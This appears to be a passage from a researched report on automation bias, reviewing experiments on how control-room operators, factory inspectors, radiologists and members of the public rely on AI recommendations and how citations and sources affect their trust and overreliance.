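|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure controller | First action | 276 s | 107 s | Yes |
| Pressure controller | Correct setting | 339 s | 259 s | No |
| Nitrogen supply | First action | 267 s | 63 s | Yes |
| Nitrogen supply | Correct setting | 361 s | 155 s | Yes |
| Temperature controller | First action | 190 s | 117 s | No |
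| Temperature controller | Correct setting | 788 s | 680 s | No |

Some of this gain probably came from earlier warning rather than better decisions, because the aid could predict a failure and recommend a response before any alarm sounded. An ordinary early-warning alarm might have produced part of it. None of the differences was significant in the hardest scenario.

Acting sooner did not clearly improve how the runs ended. Abbas and colleagues recorded which of four outcomes each run had: a safe finish, air in the tank, a shutdown or an overheated reactor. They describe the two groups' results as nearly the same.

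The effect on workload was smaller than the study's abstract suggests. After each scenario, participants rated six aspects of workload, including mental demand, time pressure and effort. Those with the aid reported less frustration, but the other five ratings and the overall score did not differ significantly between the groups. Heart rates were also somewhat lower with the aid, a difference at the edge of statistical significance in data from 31 people.

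Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening in a system and what will probably happen next. It matters for automation bias because an operator who has lost track of the process has little basis for challenging a recommendation. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups when participants rated their own awareness after each scenario. When observers questioned participants during the scenario, those with the aid scored significantly lower overall and on monitoring and intervention, but not on planning.

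Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people who worked through the full procedures took longer but understood the situation better, while those with the aid may have relied on it too much. That is plausible, but part of the gap could come from the observers' questions, which differed between the groups in content and timing. In the list given by Amazu and colleagues, participants without the aid had to explain, for example, why a particular alarm had sounded and what they intended to do, while those with the aid had to say what its suggestion was about and whether it was clear what to do and why. Observers also questioned participants with the aid earlier, sometimes in the second minute rather than around the sixth.

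Abbas and colleagues also found lower awareness among participants with the aid, although they say in their abstract and conclusion that the aid increased it. Among those with the aid, participants whose settings were closer to its suggestions scored higher on awareness. This is only a correlation, so it may be that following the advice closely kept people engaged, or that participants who understood the process better found the advice easier to carry out.

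Eye-tracking data partly support the worry about reliance. Abbas and colleagues found that, during critical alarms, participants with the aid looked at its suggestions more than at the procedures on the same screen, which they often did not consult. This saved time when the advice was sound. The experiment does not show whether they would have gone back to the procedures if the advice had looked odd.

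### Good advice that participants did not use

Many participants with the aid followed the on-screen procedures instead. Amazu and colleagues describe this as a preference for familiar methods and report that trust was a central factor. Some used the aid only when they realised they did not have time to work through a procedure. If the suggestions were as good as the researchers believed, ignoring them was underreliance, although participants who reached the same correct action through the procedure lost only time.

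Some participants also had trouble because they tried to follow the aid's short list of steps and the longer procedure at once, though the two largely overlapped. They became confused or thought that the two contradicted each other. Their performance suffered, they trusted the aid less, and some stopped using it.

A recommendation with a linked manual could cause the same problem. A manual describes a fault in general terms, while an AI answer may select only a few steps for the situation, so a difference in wording or order can look like a disagreement. An operator may then reject a correct recommendation because its source seems to contradict it. Amazu and colleagues observed the problem with the formaldehyde aid but do not report how often it occurred, so their observations do not show how common it is.

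People sometimes departed from the advice without deciding to reject it. Several did not notice a suggestion at first, and others skipped a crucial step while following one or forgot to press the acknowledgement button. In the third scenario, the reactor's cooling needed constant, abrupt adjustment, and a person working by hand could hardly match the aid's recommended settings. A log of the differences between advice and action would therefore not show whether someone distrusted the advice, made a mistake or could not keep up.

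The participants departed from human advice too. In the third scenario, a supervisor told them to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the others, but none of them focused only on that alarm. Amazu and colleagues attribute this to the number of alarms, which seems to have made it hard to ignore any of them.

Abbas and colleagues examined six of the participants who had the aid more closely. One of them, who reported more familiarity with industry than the other five, followed the on-screen procedures instead of the AI. This person failed to bring the plant under control and afterwards gave the AI a higher trust rating than a participant who had followed it.

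In some respects, these experiments are closer to plant work than AutoCAMS is, because the operators had a realistic alarm list, several screens and written procedures. But the operators were mostly students and had an hour of practice on the simulator. Two of the researchers in the study by Mietkiewicz and colleagues also worked for Hugin Expert, whose software the study used for the influence diagram, so an independent replication would be useful.

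### Factory workers inspecting circuit boards

Better evidence on both kinds of error comes from a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), 48 employees inspected images of circuit boards for missing, wrong or faulty components. They had 13.8 years of work experience on average and knew the products and the task. The experiment ran on site in summer 2021 and used an interface modelled on the factory's own.

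Each worker had 35 minutes to judge the same 200 boards, 28 of which were defective. Next to each board, they saw a picture of a faultless one, as they would at work, and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers had told them that the AI could be wrong and that a score under 90 suggested a defect was more likely.

The researchers randomly assigned workers to see either the score alone or the same score with a heat map, a coloured overlay marking where the AI detected a possible defect.

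Unlike the control-room experiments, this one contained wrong advice. The errors were the AI's own, not planted by the researchers. With 90 as the dividing line, the AI detected 92.9% of the defective boards and had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on defective and faultless boards) of 95.6%. These figures imply that it missed 2 of the 28 defective boards and wrongly flagged 3 of the 172 faultless ones, so 5 of its 200 predictions were wrong.

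Senoner and colleagues report how often workers overruled wrong predictions and how often they followed correct ones, which gives both measures of reliance. The last three rows of the table are calculated from those rates and the numbers of wrong and correct predictions.

| | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance (wrong predictions accepted) | 13.6% | 3.1% |
| Underreliance (correct predictions rejected) | 6.5% | 1.4% |
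| Mistakes per worker from accepting wrong predictions | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Mistakes per worker from rejecting correct predictions | 12.7 | 2.7 |
| All mistakes per worker, out of 200 boards | 13.4 | 2.9 |

With the score alone, workers accepted 13.6% of wrong predictions (the overreliance rate), about twice the rate at which they rejected correct ones. But correct predictions were 39 times as common, so about 95% of the workers' mistakes came from rejecting good advice. A manager who saw only the overreliance rate might wrongly conclude that these workers' main problem was trusting the AI too much, rather than too little.

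The AI alone would have made 5 mistakes. Workers who saw only its score made about 13, so their review made the results worse on this set of images. Workers who also saw the heat map made about 3, and 73.1% of them did better than the AI.

Workers also let defects through by rejecting good advice. Those who saw only the AI's score missed 18% of the defective boards, or about 5 of the 28. The AI had missed only 2, so at least 3 of those 5 were defects that its score had correctly flagged. In a plant, an inspector would make the same error by seeing a warning, finding nothing wrong with the part and passing it.

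The heat map did not slow workers down, as both groups took about 5 seconds per board. Senoner and colleagues think the map let workers compare the areas the AI flagged with what they knew about the product. It also directed them to one spot on a crowded board, which might have helped even workers who did not consider whether the AI was reliable.

The overreliance figures are less certain than the underreliance figures because each worker saw only five wrong predictions. The published percentages are consistent with 22 workers having the score alone and 26 having the heat map. If that was the split, the first group accepted 15 of 110 wrong predictions and the second accepted 4 of 130. The difference was statistically significant, but it depends on how workers reacted to the same five boards.

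The study also had no group without AI, and workers did not record a judgement before they saw the score, so the stricter measure of automation bias is not available. Some apparent rejections may have happened because workers forgot what the score meant, since the AI gave a number rather than a verdict and they had to remember that anything under 90 was suspicious.

The researchers excluded two of the original 56 workers for obvious misbehaviour, because they had approved every board, and six more who ran out of time. Including these workers did not change the conclusions. Defects were also more common in the test than on the production line, where inspectors may see far fewer and expect each board to be good. Senoner and colleagues reasonably think this hardly affected the comparison between their two groups, but it could affect the rates themselves, because an inspector who rarely sees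 a defect may be more likely to dismiss a correct warning.

These results should apply fairly well to visual inspection with a similar aid. They apply less well to the drum case, because the operator there has to combine several readings that change over time, and because the citation points only to a manual, while a heat map points to evidence on the board itself.

### Warehouse workers and algorithmic instructions

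Many warehouse workers receive instructions from software rather than recommendations. In *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) describe how workers in Amazon's order-fulfilment warehouses resist the algorithms and performance metrics that govern their work. They interpret this resistance as a form of "work game", an established term for the ways workers adapt or trick a system of work while continuing to take part in it.

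Researchers should not count this kind of resistance as underreliance without a standard for judging which instructions are right. Suppose a handheld device directs a picker to the nearest shelf, and the picker goes to another one first. The picker may have misjudged the route, may know that a pallet is blocking the aisle, or may want to keep the recorded pace at a level they can sustain all day. Only misjudging the route is clearly a failure to use good advice.

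An employer who measures reliance from the logs can also make the opposite mistake. A worker may follow every instruction, even knowing that some are wrong, because departures would hurt a performance metric or be penalised by a manager. The employer would count this as overreliance. Training the worker to be more sceptical would not help, since the worker already has doubts but no safe way to act on them. In the drum case, the equivalent would be an operator who bypasses the alarm because the company expects staff to follow the assistant.

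### Experience and time pressure

Long experience does not reliably protect people from wrong advice. Senoner and colleagues repeated their experiment with 113 radiologists in the United States, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The radiologists had an average of 13.5 years' experience in their field, about as long as the factory workers had been working. Like the factory workers, they were doing a familiar task and saw the same kind of AI score, with or without a heat map.

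| | Factory, score only | Factory, heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |
| Underreliance | 6.5% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% |

The radiologists accepted more than 40% of the wrong predictions, three times the rate in the factory. They also rejected more of the correct ones. The heat map led them to accept more of the correct predictions. They also accepted slightly more of the wrong ones, though that difference may be due to chance. Their overall accuracy still improved because correct predictions were far more common.

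The difference between the two professions probably has more to do with the task than with years of service. Factory workers could compare each board with a picture of a faultless one, which gave them a much better chance than radiologists of seeing that the AI was wrong. Radiologists had no such reference for the patient's chest, and a lesion can be small and faint. The AI also did worse on X-rays, with a balanced accuracy of 82.2%. Experience seems to help most when people can reach the answer by themselves. This is consistent with the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell by more than a third when the suggestion was wrong.

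The heat map helped lay people almost as much as it helped the factory workers. When online workers with no background in the job inspected the same boards, the map raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 points for the factory workers. This comparison does not show whether lay people would have accepted more wrong predictions than the factory workers.

Among the six participants whom Abbas and colleagues examined closely in the control-room simulator, those who knew more about industry tended to prefer the procedures, and the one who knew least relied on the AI's suggestions. Six people are far too few to establish a pattern, but if it held among real operators, experienced staff might be more at risk of rejecting good advice and newcomers of accepting bad advice.

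Time pressure may increase or decrease people's reliance on AI. Earlier reviews link it to more automation bias, and some of the control-room participants turned to the AI when they had no time for the procedures. Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend using the aid in these situations and encouraging operators to use the traditional procedures when time allows. This makes sense for an aid that is nearly always right, but operators would then depend on it most when they had the least chance to check it.

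The third scenario, which had a flood of alarms, suggests the opposite. Participants with the aid deviated more from its suggestions, opened more procedures and took longer to act than in the easier scenarios. People under pressure had trouble using even good advice. But the fault was also harder, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of time pressure.

The factory experiment doesn't show the effect of time pressure either, because all the workers had the same limit. They had about 10 seconds per board, and the typical worker needed only half of that. An inspector on a fast production line may have less spare time, and an operator facing a rising drum level may not know how much time is left.

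### The Buncefield explosion

Conventional automation contributed to a major accident when no one challenged a false reading. On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was delivering petrol to a storage tank at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London. At about three in the morning, the tank's level gauge stuck. The control-room display showed a constant level while petrol continued to flow in. The high-level alarms relied on the same gauge, so they did not sound.

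An independent switch should have stopped the delivery when the tank was too full, but it was not working because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its lever in the operating position. The tank began to overflow about two and a half hours after the gauge had stuck, and a cloud of petrol vapour spread across the site. The vapour exploded just after six o'clock, injuring 43 people but killing nobody, and started a fire that burned for days.

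The staff made an omission error when they failed to act on the rising level, although they had some evidence that the reading was wrong. The gauge showed a constant level while the tank was filling, and it had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Staff and contractors had freed it each time without finding a lasting fix. The display that showed its reading also covered many other tanks, so a line that had stopped moving was easy to overlook.

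Automation bias in one operator would not account for much of what the official investigation found. Its 2011 account of the causes put great weight on how companies had managed the site, including its maintenance and how deliveries were controlled. A reliable gauge, a padlock or better attention in the control room might each have prevented the explosion.

One accident can show that workers in a real plant may rely on a false indication, with severe consequences, but not how often staff miss such failures, because the cases where someone noticed a stuck gauge in time did not lead to a public investigation. The flat reading also looks more conspicuous in hindsight than it would have to a person with other work to do. The accident involved no AI, and the gauge gave only a wrong number, without a diagnosis, reasons or a reference to a manual. The case is therefore better evidence of the danger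 of an alarm that fails to sound than of the effect of a persuasive recommendation.

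## How the mere presence of citations changes trust

A citation may prompt a worker to open the source and check the recommendation, but it may also persuade the worker that checking is unnecessary, because a recommendation with a reference looks as though someone has already checked it. In the drum case, the operator might see the maintenance manual named under the diagnosis and bypass the alarm without opening the manual or looking at the second gauge.

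Researchers can test whether the mere presence of citations changes trust by showing people similar answers with and without citations, or with irrelevant ones. In two such experiments, citations raised trust slightly, and in one of them participants showed no sign of noticing bad references. The participants were members of the public judging answers to everyday or political questions, and the researchers asked how much they trusted the answers, not whether they would act on them.

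### Citations as a credibility signal

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a citation that nobody reads might raise trust. The first draws on the philosopher Annette Baier, who described trust as a willingness to stop monitoring someone, as when a customer leaves a car with a mechanic and doesn't watch the repair. A citation gives people a way to monitor the AI, which may reassure them even if they never use it. The second is social proof, the tendency to follow what other people seem to endorse.

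Trusting an unread citation can be reasonable, if citations appear more often with right answers than with wrong ones. The odds that a cited answer is right are

odds(right | citation) = odds(right) × P(citation | right) / P(citation | wrong).

Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time and attaches a citation to 95% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. A cited answer then has about a 94% chance of being right. If the assistant attaches a citation to every answer, that chance is still 90%, and the presence of a citation carries no information about whether the answer is right. The same is true if it always cites the best-matching passage it can find. Some AI systems also cite sources that don't exist.

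### Random citations

Ding and colleagues recruited 303 people in March 2024 through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in research. Each participant asked ten questions of their own and received ChatGPT's answers, cut to three sentences. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see zero, one or five citations per answer. Each citation was a number in brackets that showed a web address only when participants moved the mouse over it.

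Some participants saw valid citations, which the researchers found by searching Google for the text of the answer. Others saw random ones, taken from the results for earlier participants' questions. After each answer, participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 10.

| Citations per answer | Average trust | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.73 | 1,064 |
| 1 | 8.10 | 959 |
| 5 | 8.17 | 1,017 |

Trust was significantly higher with one or five citations than with none, but no higher with five than with one. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimate that valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones, so only about 0.13 points higher than with no citations.

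According to the abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random, but the evidence for this is weak. Judging from the published spread of ratings, the 0.13 difference has a standard error of about 0.1, so it could easily be due to chance. Each participant also gave about ten of the roughly 3,000 ratings, but the analysis seems to have treated them all as independent, which would make every difference in the experiment look more certain than it is.

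The gap between valid and random citations is also hard to explain. Participants looked at the addresses for only about a tenth of the cited answers, and for the rest a random citation looked exactly like a valid one. Answers with random citations that participants had looked at averaged 7.55, close to the 7.73 for answers with no citation. If people had marked answers down only when they saw an irrelevant address, those answers would have had to lose almost 3 points to produce the gap. Chance differences between the groups may explain part of it. There is better evidence for the overall finding that citations raised trust by about 0.4 points, although participants mostly did not look at them.

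### Why checking goes with lower trust

Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 cited answers, or 9.77%. An answer counted as checked if the participant moved the mouse over a citation number and saw the web address, even without opening the page. In the five-citation group, 59 of 101 people checked at least once, compared with 24 of 96 in the one-citation group. Some may have moved the mouse over a number by accident, which is more likely with five numbers than with one.

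Participants in Ding and colleagues' study gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, but checking may not have caused the lower trust. Participants chose which answers to check, and someone who already doubts an answer has more reason to look at its source. The abstract describes the result as a decrease in trust when people checked, which could suggest a causal effect.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose participants read 1,000 answers. They doubt 200 of them, rating their trust at 6, and believe the other 800, rating their trust at 8.5. They check 25% of the answers they doubt and 6% of those they believe, and checking never changes their minds.

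| | Doubted | Believed | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked | 50 | 48 | 7.2 |
| Not checked | 150 | 752 | 8.1 |

The checked answers score almost a point lower, although checking had no effect on anyone. Baier's account of trust also predicts that doubt leads to monitoring. Ding and colleagues found that participants' trust in later answers did not change significantly after they checked a citation, even a random one. To learn whether checking lowers trust, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to check.

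A plant could misread its own logs in the same way. If operators who open citations trust the assistant less, they may have already been careful before they saw any citations, rather than becoming careful because of them. The operators who most need to check may still not be doing it.

### Broken and irrelevant references

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 US adults in March and April 2024. Participants read answers that the researchers had collected from Google's AI search for nine queries, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. One group of 785 people saw the answers with clickable references, and a comparison group of 814 saw the same text without any. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the five ratings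 into a trust score.

References raised the trust score by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12 points. The effect on trust was less than a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings vary) and roughly half the size of the effect Ding and colleagues found. When Li and Aral used a computer to reshuffle participants among the groups, a difference this large arose by chance about 3% of the time. The effect on trust was larger among people without a college degree and people who did not work in technology.

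The researchers also made a second version of seven of the answers, each with one bad reference. Five of these references were broken links, and two led to irrelevant pages. Trust was only 0.02 points lower with the bad reference, a statistically insignificant difference. People spent the most time on the first answer they saw, but even there a bad reference did not significantly lower their trust. However, most people could only have discovered a broken link by clicking on it, and the other references in the same answer were valid. The result shows that one bad reference among good ones goes unnoticed, but it does not show that people would accept an answer with no real support.

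Two of Google's nine answers were wrong. One, about fighting inflation, recommended higher government spending and lower taxes, which fight deflation, and it cited an article about deflation. References still raised trust in this answer significantly. This is the closest parallel to the drum case in any of these experiments, because a real document about the wrong problem made a wrong answer more credible. The other misstated the ages at which its source recommends a vaccine booster, and references had no significant effect on trust in it. Li and Aral did not design the experiment to compare right and wrong answers, so these two results are weak evidence about how references affect trust in wrong answers.

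### Source labels on right and wrong answers

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) varied whether the answer was right. The researchers first interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29. One saw links as a sign of credibility, saying that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". Another said they would probably not check a source if they were in a rush. Links did not reassure everyone, since several had come across fabricated or dead ones.

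In the experiment that followed, 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation. The question was about houseplant care, an acceleration calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was correct or wrong; the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Below the answer, participants saw either nothing or one of several indicators, such as a confidence percentage or a row of source icons. They could not open the sources in a screenshot, so any effect of the icons had to come from seeing them.

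Participants rated their trust, learned whether the answer was right, and rated it again.

| | Before they learned | After they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the type of indicator | Very small (about 0.3% of the variation in trust) | Not significant |
| Gap in trust between correct and wrong answers | 0.08 standard deviations | 1.9 standard deviations |

Before the reveal, people trusted source icons more than a confidence percentage, by 0.16 standard deviations, but not significantly more than no indicator. The lack of a significant difference doesn't necessarily contradict the two earlier experiments. Judging from the published statistics, only about 1,040 people saw either source icons alone or no indicator, which is probably too few to detect an effect as small as the one Li and Aral measured.

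Unsurprisingly, the indicators stopped mattering once participants knew which answers were right. That is of little help in a plant, where an operator has to decide about an alarm before finding out whether the diagnosis was right. The gap of 0.08 is more worrying, because it means that participants could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones by reading them.

Participants trusted the medical answers less than the others whatever indicator they saw, both before and after the reveal, but they don't seem to have judged the medical answers any better. In their accuracy ratings, people who saw some statement of the AI's confidence distinguished correct answers from wrong ones about equally well on all three topics. If operators treated safety-critical advice the same way, they would reject more wrong advice but also more correct advice. The medical answers also ended by telling the reader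 to consult a healthcare professional, which may partly explain the lower trust.

The design of a citation may also affect trust. Law, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* that people rated wrong claims as less accurate when hovering over a citation showed the evidence itself.

### How often people check

Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Of these, 947 said they verified answers some of the time, 14 always and 39 never. Records of behaviour give much lower figures. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the March 2025 browsing data of 900 US adults and found that people clicked a source in Google's AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

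| Evidence | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Survey by Warren and colleagues | People who say they verify at least some of the time | 96% |
| Experiment by Ding and colleagues | People who looked at an address at least once in ten questions | 42% |
| Experiment by Ding and colleagues | Cited answers for which someone looked at an address | 10% |
| Browsing data from Pew Research Center | Visits in which someone clicked a source in the summary | 1% |

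These figures are compatible because some count people and others count occasions. Someone who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully say in a survey that they verify some of the time. The respondents also counted other ways of verifying, most often looking up more information online, which counts of clicked sources leave out. Even so, an employer who asks operators whether they check the assistant's sources will probably get a much higher figure than the share of citations they open.

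Li and Aral recorded slightly more clicks and about six more seconds per answer when references were present. But they counted clicks anywhere on the page, including on the rating scales, so the figures don't show how many people opened a reference. Participants spent most of the extra time on the first three answers, in sessions that averaged about 14 minutes.

### Stated trust and accepted advice

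None of the three experiments measured overreliance, because participants only rated the answers and never had to accept or reject them.

| Study | What participants rated | Were some answers wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Trust | Unknown, because participants asked their own questions |
| Li and Aral | Trust and willingness to share | Two of nine, by accident |
| Warren and colleagues | Trust, accuracy and overall impression | Yes, by design |

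Willingness to share is the measure closest to a decision, but it is only a stated intention. Trust ratings can also diverge from behaviour. In the AutoCAMS experiments, trust in the aid recovered after an early failure while checking stayed thorough. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a 2026 review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin of how people respond to AI errors, separates scepticism, verification and reliance because a person may doubt an answer and still follow it. It concludes that satisfaction and self-reported confidence are poor substitutes for measuring reliance. Kim and colleagues (2025) measured reliance and found that clickable sources reduced it when answers were wrong, the opposite of what the trust ratings might suggest.

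A simple model gives a rough estimate of how these trust effects could change behaviour. It assumes that people accept advice whenever their trust passes a fixed threshold, and that trust follows a bell curve. An increase in trust as large as Li and Aral's would then raise acceptance by at most about 3 percentage points, and one as large as Ding and colleagues' by at most about 7. The increase would be smaller if nearly everyone already accepted the advice.

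In this model, citations would make people accept more advice, both correct and wrong. That could help where workers mainly err by rejecting good advice, as the Siemens inspectors did when they saw only the AI's score. It would be harmful where wrong advice is dangerous, as in the drum case.

### Conditions for a similar effect in a plant

None of these studies tested industrial workers at their jobs. About 7% of Li and Aral's participants worked in manufacturing, but they judged answers about subjects such as tax and immigration. Blanchard and colleagues found little evidence on AI advisers provided by organisations, a category that includes employers' knowledge tools.

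These results apply to operators only if they respond to a citation of the plant's manual much as the public responds to a web link. The effect might be stronger because the manual is a company-approved authority, or weaker because experienced operators know that the manual describes every common fault, so citing one doesn't show that it has occurred. The effect was greater on people without a degree or a technology job, but that doesn't settle the question because neither is a measure of how well someone knows the industrial process.

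The extra trust would also have to change what operators do. Participants in these experiments had nothing to lose and no instruments to consult, unlike an operator in a control room. A small rise in trust might make no difference to an operator who checks the instruments anyway, but it could matter more if the citation is why they skip that check.

Finally, the effect would have to last. Participants saw between one and ten answers, usually without learning which were right. An operator may see hundreds and learn within hours whether many of them were right. Trust changed greatly after Warren and colleagues revealed the truth, which suggests that an assistant's record would eventually affect trust more than how its answers look. But workers would also come to trust an assistant that is usually right, and the experiments do not show what citations would add to that trust.

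## Whether opening and reading the sources catches wrong advice

In an experiment that measured decisions instead of trust, members of the public answering trivia questions accepted somewhat fewer wrong answers when the answers came with links to sources. But they opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, and when they opened one next to a wrong answer, they still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time. There seems to be no comparable experiment with industrial workers.

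### Sources next to right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) recruited 308 US adults through Prolific for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each participant answered eight questions with help from "Theta", which the researchers introduced as a prototype AI system. The researchers had invented Theta and prepared its responses in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity AI, a search engine built on language models.

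Each question had two possible answers. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil (about half does). To make the questions hard, the researchers wrote 32 from two children's books of surprising facts, tried them on 50 people, and kept 12 that fewer than half got right.

The experiment independently varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether a paragraph of explanation followed it, and whether three clickable sources followed it. Each participant saw each of the eight combinations once, so Theta was right half the time. Participants did not know this and received no feedback. They could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the internet themselves.

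The table gives each result first without sources and then with them. Confidence is how sure participants were of their own final answer, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Theta's answer | Agreement with Theta | Confidence | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, no explanation | 78.2% → 68.2% | 4.92 → 5.43 | 53 s → 83 s |
| Wrong, with explanation | 82.8% → 76.9% | 5.47 → 5.61 | 63 s → 86 s |
| Correct, no explanation | 67.2% → 73.4% | 4.55 → 5.50 | 63 s → 74 s |
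| Correct, with explanation | 78.2% → 79.9% | 5.26 → 5.83 | 65 s → 78 s |

Sources reduced overreliance by 10.0 percentage points when Theta's answer had no explanation and by 5.9 points when it had one. Agreement with correct answers rose slightly, so participants had not simply become warier of all Theta's answers. The effects on wrong and correct answers differed by a statistically significant amount, though Kim and colleagues do not report the rise for correct answers as significant by itself.

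The row for wrong answers with explanations is closest to what a plant worker would see, because an assistant would normally give reasons for a diagnosis. However, the gap between 10.0 and 5.9 points could be due to chance, so the experiment did not establish that sources help less when there is an explanation.

Most participants accepted the wrong answer in every version. The choice of questions partly explains this. Without sources or an explanation, participants agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right, probably because the wrong answers sounded more plausible. An operator who knows the process would probably be better able to judge the answers. The researchers did not record participants' first judgements, so the stricter measure of automation bias cannot be calculated.

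Sources made participants more confident in their final answers even when Theta was wrong. This fits the small increases in trust that other researchers found and shows that people can feel more certain while making better decisions. The confidence averages include participants who rejected the wrong answer, so these averages do not measure how confident people were in their mistakes.

Explanations had a less helpful effect. They increased agreement with both correct and wrong answers. Participants caught the most wrong answers when they saw sources without an explanation, but they also rejected more correct answers than participants who saw both. If Theta were right with probability p, the expected share of correct decisions would be

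- sources only: 0.734p + 0.318(1 − p)
- sources and an explanation: 0.799p + 0.231(1 − p)

The two are equal when p is about 0.57. If an assistant is right more often than that, people would make more correct decisions with both features, provided they responded to it as they did to Theta. An employer might still prefer sources alone for advice that would be dangerous if wrong, since a few extra rejections would do less harm than one accepted error.

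### Who opened the sources

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. The other 119 differed widely.

| Questions on which the participant opened a source (out of 4) | Participants | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 189 | 0 |
| 1 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 18 | 36 |
| 3 | 23 | 69 |
| 4 | 45 | 180 |

Participants opened a source in 318 of the 1,232 cases where Theta supplied one, or 26%. The 45 people who always opened one account for more than half of those 318 cases. In a plant, a 26% average could likewise come from a few operators who check everything and many who check nothing. If so, training the whole shift to open sources slightly more often would be a poor response.

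Participants opened sources about as often for wrong answers as for correct ones. They opened them slightly less often when an answer came with an explanation (about 24% of cases, versus 28% without one), but this difference may be due to chance.

### The gain from opened and unopened sources

The click records allow a rough breakdown of the benefit by whether participants opened a source. Theta gave a wrong answer with sources in 616 cases, half of which also included an explanation. Participants opened a source in 154 of the 616 cases.

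| Wrong answers from Theta | Cases | Participant answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Sources offered and opened | 154 | 37.0% |
| Sources offered but not opened | 462 | 24.2% |
| No sources offered | 616 | 19.5% |

Overall accuracy with sources was 0.25 × 37.0% + 0.75 × 24.2%, or 27.4%. This is 7.9 points higher than without sources. If all the participants would have been right 19.5% of the time without sources, the gain divides as follows:

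- opened: 0.25 × (37.0 − 19.5) = 4.4 points
- not opened: 0.75 × (24.2 − 19.5) = 3.5 points

By this calculation, nearly half the benefit came from cases in which nobody opened a source. The researchers assigned the sources at random, so the sources caused the total gain of 7.9 points, apart from chance. But participants chose when to open them, so the breakdown does not show what caused each part of the gain. Those who opened sources may have been more careful, more doubtful or less knowledgeable than the rest.

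Whether opening and reading the sources helps people catch wrong advice depends on how accurate those who opened them would have been without any sources, which nobody can observe. The next table shows three possibilities that fit the same results.

| Openers' accuracy without sources | Non-openers' accuracy without sources | Gain from opened cases | Gain from unopened cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4% | 24.2% | 7.9 points | 0 |
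| 19.5% | 19.5% | 4.4 points | 3.5 points |
| 37.0% | 13.7% | 0 | 7.9 points |

In the first row, opening a source raises accuracy by about 32 points, and unopened links have no effect. In the last row, opening a source has no effect, and the people who open sources would have done just as well without them. The true effect is probably between these extremes, but the experiment cannot show where. For the same reason, the gap between 37.0% and 24.2% does not estimate how much workers would gain if their employer made them open sources.

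It is unclear how an unopened link could help someone reject a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues suggest that sources may prompt slower, more careful thinking, but the times give this little support. Participants who left the sources unopened took 65 seconds on average, compared with 61 seconds for answers without sources. The web addresses may also have helped, since participants could read them without opening the links and they sometimes named a well-known publisher or the subject of the page. The 4.7-point difference between unopened sources and no sources may also be due to chance, since its standard error is about 2.6 points even before allowing for repeated answers by the same person.

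### Why opening a source often failed

The 63% failure rate after opening a source has several possible causes. The researchers recorded only clicks, so some participants may have glanced at a page without reading it. Some may have opened only one of the three sources and missed the one with the relevant fact. Others may have read the right passage but misunderstood it or trusted Theta instead.

The sources may also have been part of the problem. Kim and colleagues found that the sources were all real and relevant and tended to be accurate, but did not report how many contradicted the wrong answer. To collect sources for each wrong answer, the researchers had asked Perplexity why it was correct. A search that starts from a false assumption can return accurate pages that don't address the mistake. In the drum case, for example, a search for transmitter drift finds an accurate manual section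 on it.

People did better in the researchers' earlier study, in which 16 participants used ChatGPT and talked through their reasoning over a video call. In 11 cases, ChatGPT was wrong and the participant checked a source, and in 7 of these the participant reached the right answer. For example, one participant at first accepted ChatGPT's answer to a question about doubling a grain of rice on each square of a Go board, then checked a source, found that ChatGPT had used the wrong board size, and corrected the answer.

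Eleven cases are too few for a reliable rate. A researcher also watched these participants, who could keep questioning ChatGPT. Some asked for sources only after the researchers suggested it. They opened sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment. An operator who checks carefully during a supervised trial might check much less often on an ordinary night shift.

### Reading the source or an AI's account of it

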